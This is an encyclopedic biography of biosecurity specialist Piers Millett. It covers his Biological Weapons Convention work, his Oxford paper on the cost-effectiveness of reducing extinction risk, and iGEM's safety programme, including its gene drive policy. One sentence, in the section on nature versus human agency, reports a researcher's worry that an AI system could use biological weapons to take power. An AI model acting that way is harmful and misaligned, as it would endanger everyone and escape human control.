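# Piers Millett: a career from the Biological Weapons Convention to IBBIS

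## Training and the years at the Biological Weapons Convention

Piers Millett is a British microbiologist who became a policy specialist in preventing biological weapons and other man-made biological disasters. From 2001 to 2014 he worked for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that outlaws such weapons. He then studied extinction risks at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and ran safety and security for iGEM, a competition in which student teams build engineered organisms. After that he became the first executive director of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which promotes checks on orders for custom DNA.

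Biosafety means preventing accidents, such as a technician catching the disease she is studying or a leak from the building. Biosecurity means preventing the theft or deliberate misuse of organisms, tools and knowledge. The two usually support each other, but they can conflict. For example, a sign listing a freezer's contents protects the staff but also helps a thief.

### What the treaty bans, and who enforces it

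The BWC opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The ban therefore depends on purpose rather than a list of forbidden organisms. Members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The Sixth BWC Review Conference's *Final Document* (2006) specified that the ban covers natural and artificial agents, whether they harm humans, animals or plants.

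Such a broad ban is hard to verify by inspection, because the same strain in the same fermenter can serve a vaccine programme or a weapons programme. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversees nuclear rules and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons oversees chemical ones, but there is no equivalent standing international organisation for biological weapons. UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007) explained that the BWC itself does not provide for any institutional support.

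Member states tried to fill the gap. Millett describes their efforts in a chapter for McLaughlin and Nixdorff's *BWPP Biological Weapons Reader* (2009), a handbook from a network of non-governmental groups. A panel of government experts concluded in 1993 that some verification measures might strengthen the treaty. A second group then spent seven years and 24 sessions negotiating a legally binding protocol. It gave up in August 2001, unable to agree even on a report of its work. The disagreement continued after Millett left the UN. In August 2014, Russia was still seeking support for new talks and the United States was still calling them a return to past disagreements, according to CBW Events' *The 2014 Meeting of Experts* (2014), a set of daily reports by the independent observer Richard Guthrie.

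The treaty has no inspectors, so it relies on meetings, national laws and what its members choose to tell one another. From 2003 the members added annual meetings to the five-yearly reviews, with topics fixed in advance and conclusions reached by consensus. The treaty obliges every member to enforce the ban at home. The 2006 conference called for criminal penalties and for measures to keep dangerous organisms safe and secure in laboratories and in transit, which made biosafety and biosecurity part of the treaty's work.

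Members' reporting has been patchier. Since 1987 they have exchanged annual declarations, known as confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-risk laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and past weapons work. Millett described these in his chapter as politically but not legally binding. By 2009, he reported, 105 states had filed at least once and only nine had filed every year. In 2007, 61 states filed, the most up to then, but they made up 38 per cent of the membership, compared with nearly half of a smaller membership in 1991. A member that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but none had done so by 2006.

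### Leeds and Bradford

Millett took a BSc in microbiology at the University of Leeds, then an MA in international politics and security studies, an MRes in research methodology and a PhD in international relations at the University of Bradford. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the American non-profit that launched IBBIS, listed these degrees when it announced his appointment. This is an employer's account, but nothing in the record contradicts it. Neither NTI nor the World Economic Forum's profile *Piers Millett* dates the degrees or gives the subject of his doctoral thesis. He wrote a master's dissertation in 2000 and was signing his publications as Dr by 2006, so he completed the doctorate between those years, and it probably overlapped with his first years at the UN. An undated Virtual Biosecurity Center profile, written while he was at the UN, calls him a Chartered Biologist with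 Britain's Institute of Biology.

Bradford suited a microbiologist with these interests because its peace studies department ran a long project on strengthening the BWC, and one of its professors, Malcolm Dando, had also trained as a biologist before turning to international security. Millett's master's dissertation was called *A History of Anti-Animal Biological Warfare*. He later contributed the chapter on anti-animal programmes to *Deadly cultures* (2006), a history of biological weapons since 1945 that Dando edited with Mark Wheelis and Lajos Rózsa.

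His other Bradford work concerned the future. *Technology and Biological Weapons* (Nixdorff, Davison and colleagues, 2004), a report Millett wrote with three others, examined whether either of two proposed systems for overseeing dual-use research, legitimate research whose results could also be used to cause harm, would be adequate as biology advanced. The Fink Committee, an American expert panel, had proposed a tiered system of peer review, and a group at the University of Maryland had proposed a tighter one.

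To think about that, the four authors borrowed a three-phase forecast from analysts at the US Defense Department. In the first phase, attackers have only the few traditional agents, and defenders eventually find a counter to all of them. In the second, attackers modify those agents, but the number of useful modifications is also limited, and defenders catch up again. In the third, biologists understand so many of life's basic processes that an attacker could design an agent around any of a growing number of targets, and defenders can no longer know what to prepare for.

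The authors did not say whether peer review could cope, because they wanted to set out the range of possibilities first. The forecast is loose, covering most of a century, and its early phases are rather optimistic about how fast defences arrive. Still, if the last phase is even roughly right, some controls will hold up much worse than others. A review board that uses a list of dangerous organisms to decide which experiments to examine will miss an agent nobody has thought of yet, while a ban based on purpose will cover it.

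### The case about livestock

By 2006 Millett was a UN official, and he was arguing that governments neglected attacks on farm animals. He made the case in *Biological weapons*, an article on the website of the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. His main claim was that a biological weapon aimed at livestock can count as a weapon of mass destruction, and that governments should take the prospect of terrorists using one about as seriously as they take the threat from other weapons of mass destruction.

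He began his argument with the law. International and national definitions of biological weapons cover those that target humans, animals or plants, and "weapons of mass destruction" usually means nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On that reading, an anti-animal biological weapon is already a weapon of mass destruction.

That argument alone would be weak, because some analysts doubted that biological weapons counted as weapons of mass destruction. They pointed out that a biological weapon may kill a great many people but leaves buildings standing, and that even a small nuclear bomb would destroy far more. Some preferred the term "weapons of mass disruption". Millett responded that farm animals are property, so a disease destroys their use and value if it kills them or forces a government to slaughter them. A weapon against livestock, unlike one against people, is therefore destructive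 in the sense these analysts meant.

To show how much damage an attack on livestock could do, Millett relied mainly on Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic, which nobody had traced to an attack. The outbreak began in February, and within 29 weeks the authorities had slaughtered over half a million cattle, over 100,000 pigs and close to three million sheep. Estimates of the cost ranged from about £1 billion to tens of billions, and the government postponed a general election. He also cited a declassified British study from 1954, which estimated that the country could lose 15 per cent of its livestock in a successful attack.

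Millett's last premise was that the technical hurdles were considerably lower than for other weapons of mass destruction and "well within the reach of some non-state actors". His evidence was mostly historical. Germany ran a sabotage programme against Allied horses and livestock in the First World War, using rudimentary science, and investigators have documented it in five countries. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all later worked on weapons of this type. Millett reasoned that if states could do this with the biology of 1915, almost anybody could use the old methods by 2006.

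However, Millett's own figures show that hardly anybody had tried to attack animals or crops. A database at the Monterey Institute in California held 853 incidents involving weapons of mass destruction up to 2000. Only 25 of them (about 3 per cent) targeted animals or crops, and only four killed any animals. His examples of non-state use also fall far short of mass destruction. Mau Mau fighters in Kenya poisoned cattle in 1952, and a group of New Zealand farmers admitted in 1997 to smuggling in a rabbit disease to control rabbits as pests.

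A rare attack can still be worth preparing for if it would cost tens of billions of pounds. But the rarity of attacks does count against the premise about access. If such an attack were both easy and attractive to terrorists, there ought to have been more attempts, so either it is harder than it looks from the history or few groups want to do it. The history isn't enough to tell which, because most of it concerns governments with armies, budgets and laboratories. Millett conceded that judging the likelihood of an attack required classified information. The first step he recommended, a thorough threat assessment, is well supported, but the demand for "similar levels of dedication" is not, because it needs an estimate of probability that he did not have.

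Millett's case for calling biological weapons against animals "weapons of mass destruction" depends on counting large-scale destruction of property, while most people who worry about such weapons are worried about mass death. If property counts, the category has no obvious limit, since large-scale arson and a sustained campaign of ordinary bombing would also qualify. Millett answered critics who thought biological weapons destroyed too little, but not those who would say that killing sheep, in any number, is a different kind of loss from killing people. This does little damage to his practical point, because little law depends on the label, and the BWC bans weapons against animals whatever they are called. The label does affect attention and funding, and the 2001 epidemic is by itself a reasonable argument for using it on those grounds.

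### Thirteen years at the UN

The article's byline is also the best evidence for when Millett joined the UN. It lists him as a political officer in the Department for Disarmament Affairs in Geneva and a member of the "Biological Weapons Convention Meetings Secretariat since 2001". The secretariat was a working group of officials inside the department. *Toward a stronger BTWC*, an issue of *Disarmament Forum* from shortly before the 2006 review conference, mentions it by the same name. Millett also served in the secretariat of that conference, under the conference secretary, Richard Lennane.

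The conference created the BWC Implementation Support Unit (ISU) in December 2006, and its three professional staff took up their posts in 2007. The *Report of the Implementation Support Unit* (2007) records that Lennane became head on 1 April, Millett became Political Affairs Officer on 1 May, and Ngoc Phuong Huynh joined as Associate Political Affairs Officer on 2 August, the day the unit became fully operational.

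Several of Millett's profiles, including the Wilson Center's *Piers Millett*, credit him with "more than a decade" of work for the treaty. This is correct only if it includes his time before the ISU. He spent about six years in the secretariat that preceded the unit and a little over seven in the unit itself.

Sources disagree about his title. The World Economic Forum calls him the unit's former Deputy Head, and the Virtual Biosecurity Center called him Deputy Head while he was still at the unit. NTI and the Wilson Center call him its former Acting Head. UN papers from 2007 use neither title, and a contributor's note in McLaughlin and Nixdorff from April 2009 lists him as a Political Affairs Officer, which was still his formal post in 2014. No UN document dates an appointment as Deputy Head, and the title most likely described his standing as the second most senior person in a very small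 office rather than a separate post.

Member states had kept both the unit's staff and its mandate small. The unit was to run their meetings and prepare the papers, collect and circulate the annual declarations, help the chair recruit new members and put governments in touch with one another. The 2006 conference added that the mandate "will be limited to the above-mentioned tasks". It did not allow the unit to inspect laboratories or accuse governments of wrongdoing. The members agreed to pay for the unit until 2011 and then decide whether to keep it. They decided to keep it.

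In the first year, the three officials put the declarations online for member governments, built a database of 2,022 national laws and other measures from 119 member states, and drafted the chairman's speeches. The unit could only respond to requests for help, and it received few in its first seven years. In its first report, it complained of "very few requests for, or offers of, assistance". In August 2014 it told members that only two states had posted requests in a newer database for matching requests with offers of assistance, and that five had posted offers. Britain took this as a sign that the demand for help was more political than practical, while Iran, speaking for the non-aligned states, said the database was no excuse for doing nothing further.

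The scientific side of the work grew over time. The 2011 review conference made developments in science and technology a standing item for the annual meetings, and the ISU wrote the background papers. One of them, the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Advances in enabling technologies* (2012), surveyed progress in reading and synthesising DNA, computational tools and systems biology. Millett, a trained microbiologist, was an obvious person to work on it, but the paper was published under the unit's name, so how much of it he wrote is unknown.

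The same difficulty affects the outreach for which he later became known. The World Economic Forum says, without giving dates, that he worked closely with synthetic biologists, who engineer organisms for practical uses, and with the citizen science movement, which includes people who do biology in amateur and community laboratories. The unit's mandate let it put member states that asked in touch with scientific institutions and non-governmental groups, and in 2008 the annual meetings dealt with biosafety, biosecurity and codes of conduct for scientists. The events that ISU staff attended in 2007 were mostly gatherings of diplomats, lawyers and arms-control specialists. By August 2014 an iGEM team of students from Calgary was addressing the member states in Geneva, alongside the university departments and disarmament groups that had always come. It would be too much to credit Millett with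 that change, although he had ties to both the convention and synthetic biology. The Wilson Center lists him as a founding member of iGEM's safety committee. The 2009 handbook describes him as a supporter of a larger role for civil society, and its editors thanked him for helping to finalize the text.

Millett left while the unit's leadership was changing. According to UNODA's *News from 2014* (2014), a running log kept by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, Lennane left on 1 March 2014 and Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a senior official from the same office, arrived as temporary head on 15 May. The note announcing her arrival gives Millett's title as "Political Affairs Officer and Acting Head" and his planned departure date as 28 June. If he took over on the day Lennane left, which the log implies but does not state, he ran the unit for about two and a half months.

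CBW Events adds that Millett resigned, and that the rules did not let him apply to head the unit while he worked there. Guthrie did not say that the rule was the reason for the resignation. Millett returned to Geneva that August for the annual meeting of experts, this time as an adviser to its chair, the Swiss ambassador Urs Schmid. In November the UN announced Daniel Feakes as the new permanent head.

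## Research on extinction-level biological risk at Oxford

After the UN, Millett became a senior research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which closed in 2024. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, gave £88,922 to help FHI hire him to work on biosecurity and pandemic preparedness (*Future of Humanity Institute*, 2017). FHI was better known for its work on artificial intelligence. Open Philanthropy called biosecurity expertise a "key staffing need" there and worried that FHI's limited grasp of biotechnology might damage its credibility or lead it to miss important points.

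Open Philanthropy published the grant in March 2017 but made it in September 2016, according to later pages from Open Philanthropy and its partner foundation, Good Ventures. By June 2017 Millett was speaking at Oxford as an FHI researcher, according to the university's events site, OxTalks. He also had a post at iGEM and a consultancy during these years. In *Defusing Biological Bombs*, an interview published by Vision, he said that he studied the events with the most serious consequences rather than the most likely ones.

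### What counts as existential

The best-known result of the fellowship is *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017), a paper Millett wrote with Andrew Snyder-Beattie, FHI's director of research. They asked whether it is worth spending money to prevent a biological weapon from ending humanity.

Most biological attacks kill few people or none. Millett and Snyder-Beattie took their figures from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific's 2015 study of risky virus research. The firm counted 24 biocrimes (typically one person poisoning another) from 1990 to 2015, which caused one death in total. Of 42 bioterrorist incidents from 1972 to 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 were fatal, killing five people. States have done more harm. One Japanese attack on China in the Second World War started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people.

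*For the Good of the Globe*, an article on states' moral reasons to prevent global catastrophic biological risks, gives a common definition of the term: a "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" that governments and the private sector could not control even together. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used a rough threshold of 100 million deaths. The 1918 flu, with more than 50 million deaths, and COVID-19, with about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, both fall below it. They reserved "existential" for human extinction, including extinction that results later from a collapse of society.

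Their argument has four premises: there is a small but real chance that biological weapons will cause extinction, affordable spending would slightly reduce that chance, extinction would prevent a vast number of future years of life, and those years matter as much as years lived today. If all four are true, even a tiny reduction in the risk is well worth the money.

### The chance of extinction

Millett and Snyder-Beattie had no past human extinctions from which to estimate the risk, so they used three indirect methods, starting with a survey. At a 2008 conference in Oxford, participants gave a median chance of 2 per cent that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and 0.05 per cent that a natural one would. Spread evenly over the period, 2 per cent is about 1 in 4,600 a year. The survey was informal, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warned that the answers were probably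 subjective and unreliable. They used the two figures as their range, although the lower one concerns natural disease rather than weapons.

They then estimated the risk from laboratories that study potential pandemic viruses. Gryphon put the yearly chance of an American laboratory accident causing a global pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four, assuming that the United States does a quarter of such research. This gave a yearly chance of a pandemic of 0.016 to 0.8 per cent. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end humanity, which puts the yearly risk of extinction between about 1 in 63 million and 1 in 1.25 million.

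The authors admitted that the 1 in 10,000 figure was "somewhat arbitrary", and the result is directly proportional to it. The philosopher David Thorstad, who has criticised their work at length, points out in *Exaggerating the risks* (2023) that Gryphon's thousand-page study never mentions existential risk and models at most 80 million deaths. The study therefore supports the estimate of how often pandemics might start, but not the step from a pandemic to extinction.

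The remaining method extrapolated from past terrorism and war. Deaths in both roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold rise in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For chemical and biological terrorism, the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is about *x*<sup>−0.5</sup>, so each tenfold rise makes an attack about three times rarer. If that pattern holds for attacks of any size, about 1 in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Assuming one attack a year, and that a tenth of attacks that large would lead to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1 in 700,000. For war, they used data on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997 and assumed that biological weapons would be responsible for a tenth of the worst wars, which gave a yearly risk of about 1 in 2 million.

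This extrapolation assumes that the pattern among attacks with at most a few thousand casualties also holds for attacks about a million times larger. The result is also very sensitive to the exponent. Using 0.6 instead of 0.5 would make the estimated probability of an attack that killed five billion people about nine times lower.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie replied that methods based on history leave out the main danger, which is technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They also argued that uncertainty is not reassuring when an estimate is already very low. The arithmetic is right, since even a small chance that the true risk is much higher raises the average. But there has to be some reason to think the risk might be much higher, and part of their evidence about motives is disputed. They wrote that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult behind the 1995 nerve gas attack in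 Tokyo, sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. Thorstad says the cult never had that aim.

### What prevention would buy

Millett and Snyder-Beattie based the cost of prevention on a World Bank estimate that bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards would cost $1.9 billion to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least a fifth of pandemics. They put the cost of a century of this protection at about $250 billion. They assumed it would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 per cent but the risk of extinction by only 1 per cent, because anyone building a weapon to kill everybody would probably design it to defeat medicine.

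No data support the 1 per cent. Their reason for choosing a low number would equally justify 0.01 per cent, which would make each year of life saved cost a hundred times as much.

To value what extinction would destroy, they supposed that ten billion people would otherwise live on Earth for another 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. That comes to 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> years of life, which they rounded to 10<sup>16</sup>. The cost per life-year is then

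C / (N × L × R)

where C is the cost of the programme, N the expected number of extinctions in a century, L the life-years each would destroy and R the share of the risk that the programme removes.

The terrorism estimate is a yearly risk of 1.4 in a million, or 1.4 in 10,000 over a century. Multiplying that by 10<sup>16</sup> life-years and by 1 per cent shows that the programme would save 14 billion life-years on average. At $250 billion, it would cost about $18 per life-year.

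The cost estimates range from about 12 cents to $1,600 per life-year. If the same programme aimed only to prevent attacks that kill tens of thousands of people, it would cost at least $250,000 per life-year, and far more for smaller attacks. Millett and Snyder-Beattie concluded that reducing extinction risk is at least 100 times more cost-effective than standard biosecurity work.

That comparison makes their case look stronger than it is. Nobody would rebuild the world's health systems mainly to stop poisonings, and they acknowledged that small attacks could be prevented more cheaply. They also left out the natural epidemics that the World Bank's programme was meant to stop. The dollar figures for extinction are more informative than the "100 times" figure.

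### People not yet born

Almost all of those life-years belong to people who do not exist yet, whom some philosophers would exclude or discount. Millett and Snyder-Beattie replied that most of the detailed philosophical work on the question gives future people equal weight. But they recognised that governments answer mainly to living people, so they repeated the calculation with discount rates of 1 to 5 per cent a year.

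At a 5 per cent discount rate, the survey estimate gave costs of $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, below the roughly $100,000 that rich countries typically consider reasonable for health care. The other two estimates gave costs above that threshold, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie conceded that on those numbers ordinary health spending would be better value. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now or soon would therefore have to trust the conference survey, which they considered the least objective method, to prefer spending on biosecurity.

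Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objected that even if future people count fully, the calculation ignores every other way humanity might end. If the total risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, close to what many people who work on these risks believe, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries, rather than ten thousand or more. Preventing a biological catastrophe would then save far fewer future lives, because something else would probably cause extinction soon anyway. The odd result is that a higher total risk weakens the case for removing any one danger.

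Thorstad recalculated the costs assuming that the programme reduces biological risk only in this century. The table compares his results with the original figures.

| Estimate | Chance of extinction per century | Millett and Snyder-Beattie, no discount | Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 5% discount | Thorstad, 20% total risk | Thorstad, 1% total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | $0.125 to $5 | $1,300 to $52,000 | $250 to $1,000 | $13 to $50 |
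| Laboratory research | 1 in 625,000 to 1 in 12,500 | $31 to $1,600 | $330,000 to $16 million | $60,000 to $3.1 million | $3,000 to $150,000 |
| Power law | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 7,100 | $18 to $50 | $190,000 to $500,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 | $1,800 to $5,000 |

Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Only the survey estimate combined with a low total risk gives a lower cost. He also made his objection look weaker than it is by misprinting the lower survey figure as 0.5 per cent instead of 0.05 per cent. Correcting it would raise the upper cost in each of his survey ranges tenfold, to $10,000 and $500.

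Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, defended the original assumption in an online discussion of Thorstad's paper. He considered it reasonable to expect humanity to last as long as a typical species, and more contentious to assume that the risk stays high. The nautilus has survived for about 500 million years, and Ord argued that even a 1 in 400 chance of humanity doing the same would by itself make the 2017 figure an underestimate. He agreed that if the risk does stay high, the benefit of reducing it falls from "overwhelming" to "large".

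The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) went further in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, arguing that corrections like Thorstad's might make the benefit a hundred times smaller, but that this hardly matters if there is some chance of a future with 10<sup>52</sup> happy people. This defends the 2017 paper's conclusion with a different argument. The paper was persuasive because it needed to assume only that humanity would stay on Earth and last as long as an ordinary species. An argument that depends on a small chance of an astronomically large future will not persuade anyone who distrusts such bets, and Ord himself thought that worry was worth pursuing.

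So the dispute is largely about whether the total risk will fall after this century. Thorstad was right that the calculation depends on this, and the 2017 paper offers no evidence about it.

The paper's recommendations are more cautious than its calculations. Millett and Snyder-Beattie wanted more research before anybody spent large sums on the basis of unreliable estimates. They also wanted contingency plans for the worst cases, diagnostics and treatments that work against many diseases, and a stronger BWC. Millett's old unit in Geneva cost less than $1 million a year, while the chemical weapons organisation had a budget of about $77 million. A bigger unit would be cheap enough to justify without counting the lives of people in the distant future. In December 2017 Millett chaired an FHI event alongside the BWC meeting in Geneva, and Snyder-Beattie was to present the paper at the event, according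 to the programme for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Biological Risk* (2017).

### Nature or people

The two men also wrote a companion essay, *Human Agency and Global Catastrophic Biorisks*. Conn (2017), in *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*, reported that they attributed "the vast majority" of global catastrophic biological risk to human action rather than nature. Snyder-Beattie and two other colleagues wrote the third of those papers, on making research funders account for the risks of dangerous experiments.

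Explaining part of the reasoning to Vision, Millett described a theory that natural pathogens tend to spread less easily as they become deadlier. The question is whether scientists could get around this trade-off. He also expected dangers that nobody had yet imagined. His example was the gene drive, a technique for spreading a genetic change through a wild population, which could help control disease but could also cause harm without resembling a disease.

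Later work supports the half of the claim that says natural extinction is unlikely. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used the length of time humans have already survived to estimate that the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes is probably below 1 in 87,000. The longer record of the genus *Homo* suggests a chance below 1 in 870,000. Neither limit shows that human-made extinction is more likely. The 2017 power-law figure for terrorism, 1 in 700,000, is only slightly above the lower of these two limits.

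Forecasters have since put human-made risk higher than natural risk, though they disagree widely about its size. In a 2022 tournament described in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, biorisk experts gave a median chance of 1 per cent that engineered pathogens would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.01 per cent for natural ones. Superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, gave 0.01 and 0.0018 per cent respectively. Only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey. In *The Precipice*, Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, a category that includes permanent collapse as well as extinction. Thorstad considers that estimate far too high.

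In a later essay, *How I think about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie still attributes more than 99 per cent of extinction-level biological risk to technology, but he now thinks that even exotic biological threats are unlikely to kill everybody directly. He worries more about indirect routes, such as a pandemic that leaves too few people to rebuild industry, or an AI system that uses biological weapons to take power. Millett had suggested something similar in the *Vision* interview, saying he would be surprised if disease played no part in a global breakdown of society.

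Millett told *Vision* that he wanted governments to stop treating biologists and engineers as a problem to regulate from a distance. He thought people in both fields were well placed to foresee what their inventions might do and to notice worrying behaviour among their colleagues.

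## Safety and security at iGEM, and advisory work

During his time at Oxford, Millett ran the safety and security programme at iGEM, which gave him the chance to work with biologists on safety. iGEM began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in which students designed DNA to make cells blink, according to *Meeting report*, an account of a later competition. Five teams took part in 2004. By 2019 there were 353 teams with 6,375 members, according to Bao's slides about the programme, *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. Each team picks a real-world problem in the spring, spends the summer in the laboratory and presents its results in the autumn at a gathering called the Jamboree. Teams build with standard pieces of DNA, called parts, that others can reuse.

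Millett (2018), in *Governing emerging biotechnology*, explained why a competition like iGEM needs its own rules. Its teams work under many national laws and often adopt techniques that no regulator has rules for yet. Existing safety rules also tend to classify a piece of DNA by the organism it came from, but the risk depends on what the DNA does in the organism that receives it.

Millett was director of safety and security by December 2016 and vice president for safety and security by March 2018, a title he still held in February 2022. He later became vice president for responsibility. The date is unclear, but Bao calls the whole programme "Responsibility" in slides that include figures for 2023.

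iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2014) already set out which organisms teams could use freely and which needed approval. *Designing Safety Policies to Meet Evolving Needs* (McNamara, Lightfoot et al., 2014) presented iGEM as a place to test adaptive risk management. Millett did not co-write the paper or invent the programme, though as a founding member of the safety committee he may have influenced its early design.

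The programme's budget grew in his time. Open Philanthropy (2016) gave iGEM $520,000 over three years, mostly to hire a full-time safety officer. It hoped that governments could try out new rules at iGEM, but thought that the competition might take up most of the officer's time. It gave another $420,000 in 2018 and $940,000 in 2020 for work "led by Piers Millett". Open Philanthropy's *iGEM — Synthetic Biology Safety and Security (2020)* (2020) lists Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Millett's co-author on the 2017 extinction paper, as the investigator for the 2020 grant. The renewals show that the funder was satisfied, but they are not an independent assessment of the programme.

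### How the programme works

Adaptive risk management means regularly revising safety rules in response to the cases that come up. Millett, Binz and colleagues (2019) describe in *Developing a Comprehensive, Adaptive, and International Biosafety and Biosecurity Program* how iGEM applies this from a project's design to its possible future use.

Biologists sort microbes into four risk groups, with the most dangerous in group 4. iGEM's *Safety/White List* (2017) bans whole organisms from groups 3 and 4 and any part taken from group 4. It lets teams use low-risk organisms, such as baker's yeast and harmless laboratory strains of *E. coli*, without asking. For anything neither banned nor on the list, teams must submit a "check-in" form and wait for the safety committee's approval before acquiring it. Teams may not release engineered organisms into the environment.

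Every team also fills in a safety form twice. In 2019 the first version was due in late June and the final version, signed by the team's lead scientist, was due in mid-September. iGEM (2019) warned that a team could be disqualified immediately for missing a deadline or leaving out information.

Specialists then look for hazards the students have overlooked. According to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*, a journal article about iGEM's experience, one commercial partner gets certified biorisk professionals to read every team's forms, and another uses software to screen the DNA parts for dangerous ones. Serious concerns go to the committee, whose members include current and former regulators. Some work, such as animal experiments, needs a separate form. iGEM also rewards good safety work through its medal requirements and a special award.

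The committee and outside partners meet each year to discuss new problems, and iGEM revises the rules for the next season. During a season, iGEM can add permitted items to its *Safety/White List* (2019) but cannot remove any until the Jamboree is over. This is fair to students who have already planned their summer, but it prevents iGEM from making the list stricter for months, even if the committee learns that an item is riskier than it thought.

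A case from 2018 shows how the committee handles questions the rules do not settle. A European team wanted to order a piece of bacterial DNA from a Canadian supplier. The bacterium it came from was not on the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of states that coordinates such controls, but a close relative with a gene of the same function was. The committee judged that the team could manage the safety risk, but it was less clear whether the supplier needed an export licence, and Canada's biosecurity officials agreed. The team avoided the question by finding a supplier inside the European Union. Millett took the problem to the Australia Group's chair and then to its technical experts, though there is no sign that the Group changed its rules as a result. Open Philanthropy had feared that iGEM would have little time for this kind of outward-facing work.

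### The gene drive project

A case involving a gene drive changed iGEM's rules more than any other. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half its offspring, but it passes a gene drive to nearly all of them, so the drive can spread through a wild population. Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, but an accidental release could alter a species in many countries.

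In 2016 a team of students from the University of Minnesota set out to develop a safeguard for gene drives. They proposed to build one drive in baker's yeast that would remove a gene and turn the yeast red, and a second that would restore the gene and the original colour. Swetlitz (2016) reported in *College students almost engineer controversial gene drive*, a story for the health news site STAT, that the team also took precautions. They planned to keep one essential component separate from the rest of the drive, so that an escaped cell could not pass the whole drive to all its offspring, and they chose a strain of yeast that needed nutrients supplied in the laboratory.

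They did not finish by the October deadline. Swetlitz reported that they had assembled two of the three pieces of the reversal drive and none of the gene drive, but the team's own summary, *Shifting Gene Drives Into Reverse* (2016), described both drives as created.

iGEM's own checks did not catch the project. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, called it a "near miss" and wrote that iGEM did not realise what the students were doing until they arrived to present their work. A certified professional had read their safety form without flagging it. The university's biosafety office did not require researchers to report gene drives, and nobody had told it about this one.

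Kenneth Oye, the MIT political scientist who co-chaired the safety committee, had given STAT a different account in 2016, saying that officials knew about the project beforehand from the team's web page and saw no immediate danger. Oye is also an author of the 2022 paper. The paper's account is easier to believe because it is more embarrassing for iGEM, but some officials may have seen the page shortly before the event when the rest of the committee had not. In either case, the form and the professional review had failed.

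They failed because they were looking for dangerous organisms. The students used no pathogens, invasive species or export-controlled materials. Their organism was baker's yeast, which iGEM considers safe enough for teams to use without asking. The hazard was in what the engineered DNA was meant to do. Millett described this problem with origin-based rules in 2018.

The committee had anticipated gene drives and discussed them in September 2015, but the participants later disagreed about the outcome. Oye recalled an exploratory talk with no formal decision. Kevin Esvelt, an MIT gene drive researcher who attended as an adviser, recalled an agreement that there would be no gene drives at iGEM. Nobody told the Minnesota students of any such agreement. Millett and colleagues wrote that the committee had expected several years to prepare a policy. The project came only 11 months after the key demonstration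 in yeast.

Oye questioned the students in front of an audience of hundreds, partly to show the other teams that a gene drive was "something you don't screw around with". Esvelt told STAT that the project was not dangerous, but that undergraduates who wanted to try such work should first talk to someone like him.

Millett told STAT that the danger was a project that "either accidentally or deliberately results in something getting outside the lab". He said that no country had laws on how laboratories could use gene drives, and that some government regulators would be watching how iGEM handled them. But official guidance was starting to appear, and iGEM's *Safety Policies* (2017) cited Dutch, German and British documents on the subject.

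The committee began drafting a policy during the Jamboree and published it in February 2017. No team may work on a gene drive unless the committee grants a special exception. To get one, the students and their faculty adviser must join a call with experts, including at least one experienced gene drive researcher and one current or former regulator. They must follow safeguards that leading researchers published in 2015, and their DNA supplier must screen their orders. iGEM will not accept a working gene drive into its collection of parts.

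Defining a gene drive took longer. Millett and his colleagues say they wanted a definition based on function, because a list of techniques would soon be out of date. The 2017 definition only partly achieved this, since it began with a list of DNA-cutting enzymes built into an organism's genome. Three teams declared gene drive projects in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee decided that none of the six projects was a gene drive project. Some teams had inserted an enzyme at random places in the genome, and others were working with cells that could not pass the change to offspring. The 2019 definition began with the purpose of a gene drive, which is to bias inheritance, and excluded both kinds of work. While writing up the case, Millett and his colleagues noticed that readers might think the new list of enzymes was complete, so they changed the wording again.

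### What the evidence can show

No team had declared a gene drive project under the 2019 definition by the time the case study appeared in 2022. That could mean the policy works, but Millett and colleagues acknowledged that the extra paperwork and the high bar for approval may have put students off. Deterring students may be acceptable in a competition, but it gives them little practice if the aim is to teach them to do risky work carefully.

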